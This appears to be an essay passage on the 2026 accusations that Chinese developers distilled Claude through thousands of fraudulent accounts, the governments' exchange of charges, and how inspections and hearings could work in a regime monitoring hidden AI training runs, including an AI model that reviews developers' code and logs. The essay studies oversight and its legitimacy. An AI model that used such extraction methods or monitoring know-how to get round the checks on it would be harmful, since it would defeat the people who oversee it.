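On 23 February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but said the three had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. None had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

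In July the argument reached governments. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for American claims that Moonshot had copied a US model to build Kimi K3. Four days later, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported the counter-accusation.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* describes the advisory as more technically detailed than earlier American charges. The agencies alleged, among other things, that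 the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

China's commerce ministry answered the next day. It called the charges groundless and accused the United States of "using the crackdown on distillation as a pretext to achieve industrial monopoly", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory.

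The accusation may well be accurate. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and a company that had done nothing wrong would have had a strong reason to deny the charge in detail. But the published totals can't prove it, because they average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce over a few months. The case depends on evidence linking the accounts to the three developers and to their training, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies are known to have let the accused or a neutral expert examine the logs. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the logs, which would reveal customers' data and its detection methods, but it also competes with the companies it accused.

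Anthropic was entitled to close accounts that broke its terms, but it had no authority to issue findings against foreign developers, and China doesn't recognise American agencies' authority to do so either. The accused companies therefore had little reason to accept the charge, and the two governments exchanged statements instead of evidence. Neither side could take the dispute to a neutral body.

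An expert whom both sides trusted could have examined a random sample of the accounts, with their payment records, alongside the developers' training data. A sealed computer could also have searched that data for long passages identical to Claude's answers. Many matches would be strong evidence, because long identical passages rarely arise by chance. Finding none would prove less, since a developer could have reworded or deleted the answers. The inspection would still have exposed some of each side's secrets to the expert, and a company that expected to lose would probably refuse.

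The same American companies would be natural suppliers of an AI model to read other developers' code and logs. After this dispute, Chinese developers would have an obvious reason to object to such a monitor, and American developers could just as reasonably object to one built in China.

### Procedure when the danger is extreme

If one hidden training run could cause human extinction, hearings can seem dispensable. Catching that run would easily justify a few hundred wrongful accusations a year, and any delay might be fatal. Courts also accept that a government may act before a hearing when a danger is urgent. Someone who believes that superintelligence is close and probably lethal will find this argument very persuasive, and comparing the expected harms supports it if the danger is as great as they think.

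Legitimacy matters mainly because the people being watched supply much of the information. Abiri argues that voluntary compliance, cooperation and lasting policy depend on people recognising a power as rightful. Power meters cover only the sites where they are installed, so the search for secret data centres depends heavily on intelligence and on people who report what they know. If insiders would otherwise report half of all secret projects, and a few notorious false accusations made them half as willing to do so, they would report only a quarter. A better monitor at declared sites would not replace the lost reports. Wrongly accused operators might also share only the minimum from then on, and governments might leave the regime.

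Letting operators answer flags also improves detection, because inspectors reach the guilty sites sooner. If innocent operators can clear half of the 365 false flags in a day with records they committed to in advance, about 310 flags remain instead of 495, and about 42% of those are true instead of 26%.

How much cooperation a regime would lose is uncertain, because most research on fair procedure and obedience concerns citizens dealing with police and courts. Governments and large companies may cooperate for other reasons, such as fear of sanctions or the hope of catching a rival. When a run is hours from completion, long-term cooperation matters less, and the regulator should pause the site first.

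The emergency doesn't justify dropping the hearing, though. Once inspectors confirm that the chips are off, the run can't continue, and further delay mainly hurts the operator, who may be innocent. Regulators who fear a second, undiscovered site have more reason to find out quickly whether they accused the right site.
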